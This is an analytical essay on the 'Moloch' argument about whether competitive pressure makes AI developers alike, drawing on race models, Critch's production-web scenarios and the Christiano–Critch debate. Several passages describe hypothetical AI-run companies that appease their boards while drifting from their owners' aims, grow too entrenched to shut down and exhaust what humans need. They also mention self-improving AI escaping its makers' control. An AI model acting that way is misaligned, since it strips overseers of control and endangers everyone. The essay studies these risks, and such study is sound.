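# The Moloch argument: does competition make all AI developers alike?

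## What Scott Alexander argued in "Meditations on Moloch"

People who write about the dangers of artificial intelligence often use "Moloch" as a nickname for competition that produces results none of the competitors wants. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area who writes under that pen name, gave the word this sense. His blog, Slate Star Codex (now Astral Codex Ten), became a gathering point for the rationalists, a loose community of writers and programmers with a long-standing interest in AI. In *Meditations on Moloch* (July 2014), he argued that when competitors gain an advantage by sacrificing something they value, their rivals have to do the same, until nobody has it any more. Most of the essay is about rats, factories, armies and legislatures, and AI comes up near the end. Later writers have applied the argument to the companies and countries that build advanced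 AI, and some conclude that it matters little which one leads. The essay doesn't fully support that conclusion and in one respect contradicts it.

Alexander took the name Moloch from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl". In the poem's second part, Ginsberg borrows a god of child sacrifice from the Hebrew Bible and blames him for prisons, armies and poverty. The linguistics blog Language Log (2025), in *"Moloch's bargain"?*, counted 39 uses of the name in that part. Alexander reads the poem as an answer to the question of who keeps the system going if everyone hates it. Nobody does, which is why he uses the name. Picturing the system as a demon shows how little it resembles an agent, since no one is in charge to persuade or depose.

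A thought experiment early in the essay shows how this could be possible. In it, a country has two rules. Every citizen must give themselves painful electric shocks for eight hours a day, and all citizens must unite to kill anyone who breaks a rule, criticizes one or fails to enforce one. If everyone expects everyone else to enforce the rules, obeying is the safest choice for each person, and the rules can last forever even though there is no dictator and no one supports them.

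### How the process works

The shock country stands still. Alexander's main subject is a process that moves, and moves downward:

1. Several parties compete for some X, such as food, sales, votes or military strength.
2. A chance comes up to get more X by giving up something else the parties value.
3. Some of them take the chance and pull ahead.
4. The others copy them, or lose and disappear.
5. The survivors stand about where they stood before relative to one another, but all of them are worse off, because they no longer have the thing they traded away.

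Alexander describes a "multipolar trap," in which each competitor must give up something they all value or lose to those who do. Competitors face the same choice again whenever another chance arises to gain an advantage this way.

Alexander's rats live on an island full of food, and at first they have spare time to make art. Each pair raises a dozen young, and the population soon reaches about ten thousand, the most the island can feed. From then on, some rats in every generation starve. One sect gives up art and uses the time to look for food, so slightly fewer of its members die. The advantage can be small. If, to use invented numbers, the artless rats leave 5 percent more surviving descendants per generation and start as one rat in a hundred, they are the majority after about 95 generations and 99 percent of the population after about 190. The island still holds ten thousand rats, as hungry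 as before, but there is almost no art. A sect that tried to revive it would shrink for the same reason.

Alexander applies the same reasoning to a garment-factory owner who runs a sweatshop on a thin margin and may want to pay his workers more. If he does, his prices go up, customers move to cheaper rivals and he goes bankrupt. Many of those rivals may share this wish, but none of them can act on it without a guarantee that the others will not undercut them. A kind owner and a greedy owner therefore pay the same wage. Alexander explicitly distinguishes this argument from the complaint that capitalists are greedy. Some are, but in a sufficiently harsh market their greed does not explain the wages they pay.

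The simplest version of the trap is the prisoner's dilemma. Two suspects who cannot make a binding deal each choose whether to stay silent or betray the other. Betrayal shortens a suspect's own sentence whatever the other does, so both betray, and both spend longer in prison than if both had stayed silent.

Rats and factory owners both illustrate the five steps, and Alexander likens one to the other, but they differ at the fourth step. Art disappears from the island because the rats who cared about it left fewer descendants. A garment factory owner can survive by changing what he does, and may still wish he could do otherwise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already noted both possibilities in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), where he briefly considered beings who enjoy art, play and friendship and must compete with more efficient beings who do not. He wrote that some of them might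 survive, but only by losing those inclinations or permanently suppressing them. The difference between losing a value and suppressing it matters a great deal for the question of who should lead in AI.

### Strong traps and weak ones

The essay gives fourteen examples, some grimmer than others. In the first ten, competition is so intense that holding on to a value can be ruinous. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the rats and the sweatshop, these include arms races, in which countries buy weapons mainly because their neighbors do; cancer, in which cells that devote all their resources to copying themselves crowd out cells that cooperate; and tax competition between jurisdictions trying to attract businesses.

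In the last four examples (education, science, government corruption and the US Congress), some outside force, usually social stigma, keeps competition from producing its worst outcome, but the system still fails to improve. Scientists could agree that journals should register studies in advance and publish negative results, yet a researcher who adopts stricter methods alone will have fewer striking findings, and a journal that does so alone will look duller than its rivals. Science therefore continues, but with wasted effort. Alexander says competition pushes participants down to bare subsistence only in the intense cases. Even there, he describes the rat example as the trap in its pure theoretical form, which real evolution only approximates.

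Anyone who applies the essay to AI therefore has to say which kind of competition AI developers are in. A company that loses some customers because it tests a system for an extra month faces a milder penalty than a rat that starves.

### What holds the process back, and why it might stop doing so

Alexander asks why life is as good as it is if traps are everywhere. He gives four reasons, then argues that technology will weaken each of them.

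One thing that restrains competition is excess resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it can eat without fighting, and for a while they can survive even if they are inefficient. Alexander thinks humanity is living through a similar period, which is why there is room for philosophy and music. He calls it the "dream time", a phrase he takes from the economist Robin Hanson. It would end if minds could run on computers and copy themselves. Population growth now depends on pregnancy and about fifteen years of childhood, but Bostrom estimated that a population of copied minds might double in days or less. No economy grows that fast, so average income would fall until the copies could barely pay their running costs.

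Physical limits are another restraint. A slave owner who withholds food and sleep gets less work out of his slaves, so cruelty becomes unprofitable well before it reaches its worst. Machines that need neither food nor sleep remove this restraint.

Some competitions also reward serving people. An Ethiopian coffee plantation competing to survive still has to grow coffee that Americans will buy and offer wages that Ethiopians will accept. Politicians have to win votes. Alexander regards this as one of civilization's great achievements, but a fragile one, because it protects people only where competitors must satisfy them to win. If the plantation finds a pesticide that harms customers without their knowing, it will use it. If it finds a robot that picks coffee more cheaply, it will no longer consider the workers' welfare. If machines did every job better than any human, most people would have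 neither labor to withhold nor money to spend. Democracy is similarly vulnerable to propaganda, which becomes more effective as technology improves.

The last restraint is coordination, meaning agreements and some way to enforce them. Governments coordinate by law and force, and students do it on a small scale when they shun classmates who cheat. Alexander's case that this restraint will weaken is less convincing than his case for the other three. He grants that the internet helps people organize, but replies that coordination works only when the people coordinating hold most of the force, and a superintelligent machine would have more power than everyone else combined. That reply applies only once such a machine exists, and it leaves open how well people might coordinate beforehand. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, wrote that surveillance and reliable lie detection would make worldwide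 coordination easier, while cryptography might make some forms of it harder.

Alexander expects one of two endings unless some extraordinary effort prevents them. Either a superintelligence uses up everything else in pursuit of some arbitrary goal, or minds that can be copied and can edit themselves compete until they have discarded art, love and finally consciousness.

### The Gardener

Alexander describes the opposite of a trap as a garden in which one gardener decides what grows. The most familiar version is absolute monarchy, and he sees a trade-off in it. A ruler with no rivals doesn't have to sacrifice anything to competition, but everyone is subject to the ruler's whims, and the ruler may be someone like Stalin.

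A garden in one country does not solve the problem. If a nation bans dangerous research and makes its economy serve human ends while other nations do neither, it must match them, spend more and more on its defenses, or go under. Bostrom had made the same argument in terms of evolution ten years earlier. A local power can protect worthwhile but inefficient ways of life within its borders, but selection then acts among the powers themselves. He added that this could happen quickly, because a power that expects to lose may drop its protections before any rival overtakes it.

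Alexander wants a "Gardener over the entire universe", a ruler with no rivals that pursues what humans value, and he proposes a superintelligent AI for this role. He thinks this is feasible because an AI that can design better AIs might improve so fast that it leaves every competitor far behind and can then suppress competition permanently. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a series of essays on otherness and control, identifies the Gardener with what Bostrom calls a singleton. He concludes that Alexander is willing to run a substantial risk of a tyrant like Stalin to end the destructive competition that Moloch represents.

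Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain. The agency could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a powerful machine, and it need not be benevolent. Today, rivals can overtake a bad government, take in its emigrants or set its people a better example. None of these remedies exists under a singleton, so if it goes bad, the whole civilization does too.

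The essay gives two answers on whether a competitor's values matter. While many competitors of similar strength are locked in an intense race, their values stop mattering, and a kind factory owner ends up acting like a greedy one. Once a single competitor has won for good, its values decide everything. Alexander thinks the gap between first and second place matters a great deal. If several entities reached runaway self-improvement at once, he writes, "we would be super-doomed". He does not assert leader-indifference, the claim that which developer leads makes little difference to how advanced AI turns out. His hope depends on the winner being "something on our side", which assumes that possible winners differ.

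Alexander's more recent views seem similar. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticizes a new post in which Alexander argues against the idea that worried employees of AI companies should quit and alert the public. On Buterin's account, Alexander wants to keep open a plan in which the "good AI companies" build dangerous systems with as long a lead as they can get, use the lead to make them safer, and release them only when less careful rivals are about to catch up. Buterin finds this the reverse of the ideals he admired in Alexander's earlier writing, but it fits the ending of the 2014 essay, where the outcome depends on who gets far enough ahead.

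### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who apply the essay to AI developers often conflate leader-indifference with two other claims. The first is convergence of practice, the claim that rival developers come to act alike, meaning that they test their systems about as thoroughly, release them about as fast, and make or drop similar safety commitments. The second is convergence of values, the claim that they come to want the same things.

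The garment trade shows why similar practice is poor evidence of similar values. An owner who regrets paying low wages has the same costs as one who pays them gladly, so price competition favors neither, and the two might behave quite differently if the pressure lifted. Inferring similar values from similar practice requires a further premise about how values change. Perhaps people who act against a value for long enough stop holding it. Or perhaps investors and boards replace leaders who hesitate, in which case firms come to resemble the rats more than the factory owners. Either could be true of AI companies, but showing that would require evidence about those companies.

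Convergence of values does not imply leader-indifference either. Suppose two developers both want to control the most powerful AI in the world, each for itself. The rest of humanity may fare very differently depending on which of them succeeds. Or suppose both sincerely want AI that is good for everyone, but one has the skill to build it and the other loses control of its system. Leader-indifference requires that the shared aim is not something each developer wants only for itself, and that the developers are about equally able to achieve it.

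One can also argue from developers' similar practices that it doesn't matter who leads, without claiming that their values are alike. If competition keeps every developer from acting on its values, it hardly matters what those values are. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has since developed a related idea, of processes whose results hardly depend on who carries out which step, and Alexander returned to AI races in a 2023 post. The argument from similar practices works only if competitive pressure never eases. If one developer gets so far ahead that no rival can constrain it, it can again act on the values it suppressed during the race, and it will have the most power to do so then.

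## The case that it matters little which developer leads

Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, suggests that who controls the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at a wide range of intellectual work, or AGI) might matter less than how we handle the fight for control. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) is the fullest attempt to show how this could be true. Critch tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction, but no single person, company or machine is the cause. He asks readers to focus on the process the characters are part of, rather than on the characters themselves.

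### The restaurant and the production web

His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different moments, and whoever leads takes more responsibility for the route, but the group ends up at the same place. Critch adds that anyone who wants to keep one member away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than to separate that person from the group.

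The AI version is a scenario called the "production web". Competing firms sell software that can do a manager's job, and companies that decline to use it fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another. Human-run banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose track of what the companies are doing. Because goods are cheap and plentiful, nobody can make a legal case that the companies are causing harm. Even their own boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. By the time people understand that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The companies then gradually use up or ruin the farmland, water and oxygen that people need but machines do not.

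Critch retells the story with the roles changed, and everyone still dies in each version. In one, the software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate themselves and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the automated companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind.

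Competitive pressure connects the stories. Critch describes it as a control loop, a mechanism that corrects deviations as a thermostat does. A company that keeps its human managers loses business to companies that do not, so automation continues without it. He concludes that aligning a single company or AI system (making it pursue what people want) or shutting it down will not be enough to stop such a process, and may even be harder than changing the structure around it. He counts the "race to the bottom" on safety among AI companies as a process of this kind, because a company that holds on to its standards falls behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier, so those willing to abandon safety may get there first. In that case the leader would be reckless whichever company it was, because more careful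 developers would have fallen behind.

Critch does not go so far as to claim that it matters little which developer leads. He considers his view complementary to the ordinary one, which looks at what each agent wants and does, much as biology and chemistry are complementary descriptions of the human body. The ordinary view suggests making sure that every agent strongly prefers human survival, and his own suggests reducing competitive pressure. He considers both valuable and "arguably necessary". He also mentions research showing that competition has sometimes led industries to raise their standards. His stories are illustrations in which he chose which details to vary, and none of them includes a company with a long lead that decides to stop. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disputed the argument in a reply.

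Critch lists "Meditations on Moloch" as a forerunner but mistakenly says that it does not directly mention AI. The essay discusses superintelligence at length.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race to the bottom mathematically, and economists are still extending the model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

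A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who builds the AI, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, one leads by 0.2, and each has an enmity of 0.5 toward the other. If the leader starts at full safety and the trailing team lets it win, the trailing team gets a payoff of 0.5. If the trailing team cuts its own safety to just under 0.8, it overtakes the leader and its expected payoff is just under 0.8. The trailing team would therefore overtake, so the leader has to cut its own safety to prevent that.

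The cutting stops where overtaking no longer pays. When the leader's safety is s, the trailing team gets s × (1 − e) by staying behind. To overtake, it has to go below s − 0.2, and its expected payoff is then slightly less than s − 0.2. Staying behind is at least as good once s × e is no more than 0.2. The general result is

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

In this example, the leader's safety is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If enmity were 1, the leader's safety would fall to 0.2. If enmity were 0.2 or less, the leader could take every precaution and still win.

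Cutting safety leaves both teams worse off, as in the trap Alexander describes. The leader's payoff falls from 1 at full safety to 0.4, and the trailing team's falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The more capable team wins either way.

The number of teams also affects the risk. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give an average chance of disaster of two in three with two teams and five in six with five teams. Knowledge of capabilities can also raise the risk. If two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster falls to one in two.

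None of these results depends on which team is which. If the two teams in the example swapped places, the chance of disaster would still be 60 percent, so an outsider who only wanted to avoid disaster would care about the size of the lead and the level of enmity, but not about which team led. But this is because Armstrong and colleagues assumed that all teams draw their capabilities from the same range, share the same level of enmity, and get the same safety from a given amount of caution. The model shows how competition could outweigh the differences between developers if those differences were small, but not whether they are small.

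### How belief in a difference feeds the race

In the model, if every team believed that it made no difference who won, and none had a private stake in winning, enmity would be zero and no team would cut precautions to get ahead. The belief that it matters who wins is therefore part of what makes the race dangerous. This applies especially to developers who entered the race because they distrusted the others.

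A change in one team's attitude would not be enough, though. The calculation above depends only on the trailing team's enmity, so a leader that stopped caring who won would still lower its precautions to 0.4. Otherwise, it would let a less capable team win with even fewer precautions.

Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and later led a research infrastructure team there, describes the same feedback in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh 2026), published that November, about three months after leaving. Zarkesh grants that Anthropic was founded on a sincere premise and attracts altruistic people, but argues that the trouble follows from that premise. Anyone who thinks Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and then finds it easier to justify compromises on safety that keep it there. Zarkesh says the company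 was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually saw progress toward AI that improves itself as desirable. Zarkesh also cites changes to Anthropic's safety policies, including the removal of a commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions.

Enmity is a fixed number in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but Zarkesh thinks racing raises it. A company that justifies pushing the frontier by saying it can't trust others to lead has an incentive to keep thinking badly of them, since a kinder view would undercut its reason for racing. Zarkesh thinks individuals have a similar incentive, because people who see themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may do harm. Distrust between companies could also hinder a slowdown. Any method of pacing AI development will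 favor some companies, require some trust between them, and face reasonable objections. A company that distrusts its rivals may struggle to separate those objections from its own interest in staying ahead.

This is the testimony of one former employee. It plausibly explains how a low opinion of rivals could sustain itself, but that opinion may be correct even if it is convenient. Zarkesh also does not claim that all developers are the same. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, such as delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers to safety work, and says the company is in an extraordinary position to do good.

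Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In his post, he said that neither company is acting responsibly and that both are racing toward self-improving superintelligence (quoted in Smith 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*). Evan Hubinger, a researcher who uses "we" when discussing Anthropic's plans, agreed with him about the danger but said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. The two statements are compatible, because a company can try its best and still race. This is what we would expect to see if developers came to act alike without coming to share the same values.

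Distrust can do damage even if it is mistaken. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms with identical payoffs, so neither is more responsible than the other. Once the risk of disaster is high relative to the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop if the other stops, and otherwise wants to continue. If both are known to be rational and each sees at once when the other stops, they can coordinate, which limits how far competition pushes the technology. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop, and assume that news of a stop arrives late. When the suspicion is strong enough, the firms race until disaster strikes, even if both were willing to stop. With moderate suspicion, they might either stop at once or race until disaster strikes. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google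 DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

### Racing for profit

A race can continue without any of these beliefs. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, enmity measures how much a team would rather win than see a rival win. That preference can come from a desire for money or status as well as from ideals. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to firms to argue for a windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to give away a large part of any extraordinary profits. A company that expects to keep less of the prize has less reason to cut corners to win it.

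*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) leaves out developers' ideals. Three labs compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. A common rule on how much computing power they put into research would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1 percent. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the risk falls by much less.

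These numbers are illustrative, not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of the commercial contest so that the labs would choose to race at the assumed speed. In the baseline, the contest accounts for about 65 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead, the contest accounts for 44 percent. Most of the rest arises because each lab bears only part of the danger it creates. The exact shares deserve little weight, but the mechanism doesn't depend on them. Labs could race for the prize even if they had no opinion about one another's values.

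Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study how the number of firms affects the risk. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" but slows the firm down. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom.

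They also find a critical market size. Firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is smaller than this and to lose when it is larger, yet they race even when they expect to lose. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that this happens because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by a different method and calls the conditions that produce it the "suicide region".

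Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical size. Below it, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm has room to spend on safety as well as speed, while above it they make AGI more dangerous. Restricting computing power could therefore help or hurt, depending on how many firms are competing.

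This model, like the others, assumes that firms are interchangeable. Being first is enormously valuable to any firm, and doom destroys all of them no matter which one caused it. The outcome therefore depends on the number of firms and their resources, not on their characters. But it matters who the competitors are once they can differ, as they do when Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues turn to policy and consider a government project that puts safety ahead of speed. According to UChicago Harris, such a project could improve the outcome and encourage private firms to be more careful. A private firm that could convincingly commit to going slower should also lead its rivals to slow down.

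### If AI is an ordinary technology

Two other arguments also conclude that it matters little which developer leads, and neither depends on competition making developers alike. One comes from Alexander's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023), which responds to people who oppose delaying AI because China might "win". He argues that electricity, cars and computers made Edison, Ford and Gates rich, but every developed country now has all three technologies and the balance of power hardly changed. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, where a country two years behind has a somewhat worse version.

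Alexander makes two exceptions. The first is a case where unaligned AI could destroy humanity and one company has worked out how to align it. That company should then reach the dangerous level before companies that don't care, though he would rather everyone cooperated in using the solution. The second is a fast takeoff, in which an AI improves itself so quickly that a six-month lead turns into an unbeatable advantage overnight. Alexander was skeptical of this in 2023, and thought an AI that changed so fast would probably escape its makers' control anyway.

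The exceptions are large because they cover the situations that worry people who talk about AI races. If Zarkesh is right that Anthropic now considers progress toward self-improving AI desirable, at least one leading developer is working toward the feedback loop that a fast takeoff depends on.

Alexander also argues that the winner would matter little even if AI did transform everything and stayed aligned. There would be so much wealth that disputes over dividing it would be pointless, and a ruler nobody could overthrow would not need to put people in camps to prevent revolt. He thinks that Xi Jinping, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg would all be decent enough to let people enjoy the results, and that choosing among them is not worth a lower chance of survival. This is almost the reverse of the Moloch argument, because abundance rather than scarcity makes the leader's values unimportant. It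 also assumes that rulers are cruel mainly because they are afraid. Alexander admits that his argument depends heavily on the winner not being a sadist.

### If anyone builds it

The bleakest version of this case holds that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, whoever built it. Eliezer Yudkowsky states this thesis in the title of his 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The conclusion doesn't depend on competition, though competition could make the end come sooner. A comment on *AI and the Probability of Conflict* describes rival operators who wrongly believe that their systems will do what they want, run them at ever greater power, ignore or patch over the warning signs, and die along with everyone else.

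On this view, winning the race brings no benefit. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) argues that betraying rivals no longer benefits a developer if building AI dooms everyone. A developer gains nothing by building it if a rival does, and brings about its own doom by building it if no rival does, so refraining is the best choice in either case. The firms studied by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues race because doom is only a possibility for them and the winner might survive to benefit. Developers who were sure of doom would have no such reason to race, so anyone who holds this view has to explain the present race by saying that the developers do not share it.

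Goertzel (2026), who has worked on AGI for decades, calls the thesis "extremely incorrect" in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*. Hubinger, in his reply to Coxon, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He also wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". If no developer has a plan that works, it makes little difference which of them builds superintelligence first, unless one is more likely than the others to find such a plan or to stop if it hasn't found one.

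## The case that the leader's values still matter

Competition makes the leader's identity unimportant only if it is strong enough to override what developers want and stays that strong until nobody can change the outcome. Critics of Alexander's essay doubt that real competition is often like this.

### How much room competitors have

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger from the same rationalist circles, began a series of replies to the essay in December 2019. He thinks people who despair about Moloch treat nearly every contest as perfect competition, the textbook case in which so many interchangeable sellers chase the same customers that none can afford any extra cost. In such a market, competitors must make any sacrifice that brings an advantage. Mowshowitz reviews Alexander's examples and finds that most turn out better than this. Few employers pay as little as the law allows. Most people die of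 something other than cancer. The United States has long complained that its allies in Europe and Japan spend too little on their armed forces, which would be hard to explain if an arms race forced every country to spend all it could.

This is good evidence that competitive traps often leave people some choice. It is weaker evidence about the future, because Alexander already agreed that life is better than his traps suggest, and argued that technology would remove the reasons it is better.

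Another critic thinks the essay's gloomy conclusion depends on assuming that people are completely selfish, and that the result would change if they were only 95 percent selfish. In the country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks, someone would eventually tell their family over dinner that the system is senseless. The rules would require the family to kill the speaker, but they wouldn't, and the idea would spread between households.

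We can check the 95 percent figure with one of Alexander's own examples. A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each earns $1,000 a month if the water is clean. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every farm runs one, each earns $700. An owner who then disconnects the filter gains $299 and costs the other 999 owners $1 each. The owner will keep it running only if they value a neighbor's dollar at least about 30 percent as much as their own. At 5 percent, the owner counts the harm to the neighbors as only about $50, which is less than the $299 gain, and disconnects the filter.

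A little unselfishness won't always change an executive's decision, but it is much more likely to when the potential harm is enormous. An extra 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. An executive who valued a stranger's life at a thousandth of their own would still count that as 80,000 times worse than their own death. Executives who race anyway presumably think that they are adding far less risk than this, or that a rival would do worse. If so, they race partly because of a belief that another leader might not share.

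Competitors can also escape a race in ways that the simplest models omit. PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com were bitter rivals around the start of 2000, and many PayPal employees worked 100-hour weeks to beat X.com. Then both sides began to fear that a financial crash would ruin them before either could win, and they merged on equal terms.

The leading AI developers are few, rich and unevenly matched, so their market is far from perfect competition. They have some slack, meaning spare resources or a lead that lets a competitor act on its values without being driven out, but they can lose it. Carl Shulman, a co-author of *Racing to the Precipice*, points out that a company whose models are a few months behind may lose money on every sale while its competitors earn margins of 50 percent. The leader also loses slack as rivals catch up. In the earlier example from that paper's race model, halving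 the lead to 0.1 would halve the leader's safety and raise the chance of disaster from 60 percent to 80 percent.

### Competing now and choosing later

A competitor might not need slack to keep its values. Suppose one AI-run company wants to fill the world with paperclips and another wants people to flourish. Both need resources first. The second company can copy whatever strategy gains the paperclip company the most resources, automating as quickly and investing as much, so that neither pulls ahead. When the contest ends, each spends its share on its original goal. Paul Christiano calls this strategy-stealing. If it works, competition makes the two companies' practices identical without changing their values.

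The second company can even afford to spend something on people along the way. Christiano describes a much gentler competition than the one among Alexander's rats. In his example, the average participant in an economy saves 99 percent of their income and someone with other priorities saves 95 percent. He estimates that by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that person's share of it will have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate, the loss is closer to a third.

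In a 2021 comment on Critch's stories of automated companies that use up what humans need to live, Christiano asked at what point a company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders would do something they didn't want. Such a company would also automate fully, trade with the other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could. But if food and oxygen were running out, Christiano argued, its AI should work as hard to secure them as other machines work to secure electricity, and it should warn the board well before then.

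Critch replied that the board itself would loosen its control. At first, the automated chief executive meets with the board regularly to check that it is doing what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them, perhaps after the system has warned that its decisions will drift from the directors' wishes. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law may prevent one. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, and in his scenario it declines through steps that each board approves.

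Christiano answered that a system which keeps its owners content from day to day while drifting away from what they really want is misaligned, and that preventing this is a normal part of alignment research. Critch then described a faction that cares only about power and makes its society more productive, so that a rival society has to let a similar faction grow. Christiano asked why such people would outcompete others who care about human flourishing but invest just as much. Critch replied that groups with simple, shared values might cooperate better with one another. Christiano doubted this too, because a company that gave its insights away to foreign competitors would lose to one that sold them.

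Christiano and Critch did not settle their disagreement. During the discussion, Critch put the chance of a race to the bottom between cultures that ends in human extinction this century at 10 percent or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3 percent at most. If Christiano is right that the stories depend on a failure to align AI with its owners, a developer that was better at alignment could make a large difference. On Critch's view, even a careful developer could end up giving away its own control.

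In a July 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith argued that Alexander's essay treats two problems as one, though they need different solutions. One is the arms race, where both sides would prefer smaller arsenals and so have a reason to make a deal. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about this problem, since better technology may make deals easier to enforce. The other problem is harder, and arises when good values are themselves a handicap in competition.

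His main example is a "locust-like" value system, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Locusts would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent sooner, but a paperclip maximizer would not, because it wants to use the galaxy for paperclips. Anyone who wants the galaxy for something else cannot copy the locusts without destroying it, and cannot bargain with them because they value the waste itself.

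More ordinary values can also make strategy-stealing harder. A competitor that refuses to lie or steal is at a disadvantage if lying and stealing work. One that cares about humans has to protect their fragile bodies, and one that stops to reflect may lose to one that doesn't. Carlsmith concludes that the assumption behind strategy-stealing may well be false in important ways. The obvious remedy is to stop the most ruthless competitors from arising, but this could require a frightening amount of central control, and he leaves open whether it is feasible. He also leaves open how bad a locust world would be. Locusts would need great intelligence to build spaceships, and their world might contain a good deal of consciousness if consciousness comes with intelligence.

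Strategy-stealing could preserve an AI developer's values about how to use a victory, such as generosity, through a race, but it does not help preserve values about how to compete, such as caution. A company can race like its rivals and still intend to share the proceeds with everyone. But if it skips safety tests and the untested system causes a catastrophe, it can't make up for the missed tests later.

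### If one developer pulls far enough ahead

The freedom to choose later matters most if one developer wins outright. A ruler without rivals can do what it likes, as Alexander's hope for a "Gardener" implies, so its values when it wins could shape everything afterward.

That requires the kind of fast takeoff that Alexander was skeptical of in 2023. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, is skeptical too, because an AI could keep accelerating its own improvement only if the returns to extra intelligence did not diminish, and most returns in the real world do. The lead also has to be very large, since, as Millidge notes, being more powerful than any one rival is different from being more powerful than all of them combined. A developer with 30 percent of the world's AI capability might be well ahead of every rival and still lose to an alliance of them. The winner must also control its own AI. Otherwise,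 the AI's values will decide what happens, and the developer's values will matter only to the extent that they affected how carefully it built the system.

Even if all this holds, the race may change the winner's values before it wins. A company that pursues money and computing power for years as a means to good ends may start wanting them for their own sake, and Carlsmith thinks competition favors companies that do. The power-seeking faction Critch describes could take over a company or country from within while its founders are still nominally in charge. The race may also select for the developers who worry least about risk, since they have the least reason to slow down.

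These pressures give us reason to distrust what a developer said about its values when it was founded, but they don't make all winners alike. The race rewards speed and a tolerance for risk, but it puts much less pressure on a developer's views about who should share in the benefits or whether anyone should be able to overrule it later.

The leader's values could matter even if all the developers mean well. Shulman argues that most people have reason to oppose giving absolute power to any form of utilitarianism, the family of theories on which we should bring about as much good as possible overall. A sincere and altruistic ruler who counted only pleasure as good might take the resources that living creatures need and use them to produce pleasure more efficiently. Other people would be much safer under a less idealistic winner who was willing to leave them alone.

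### Whether a leader can change the race

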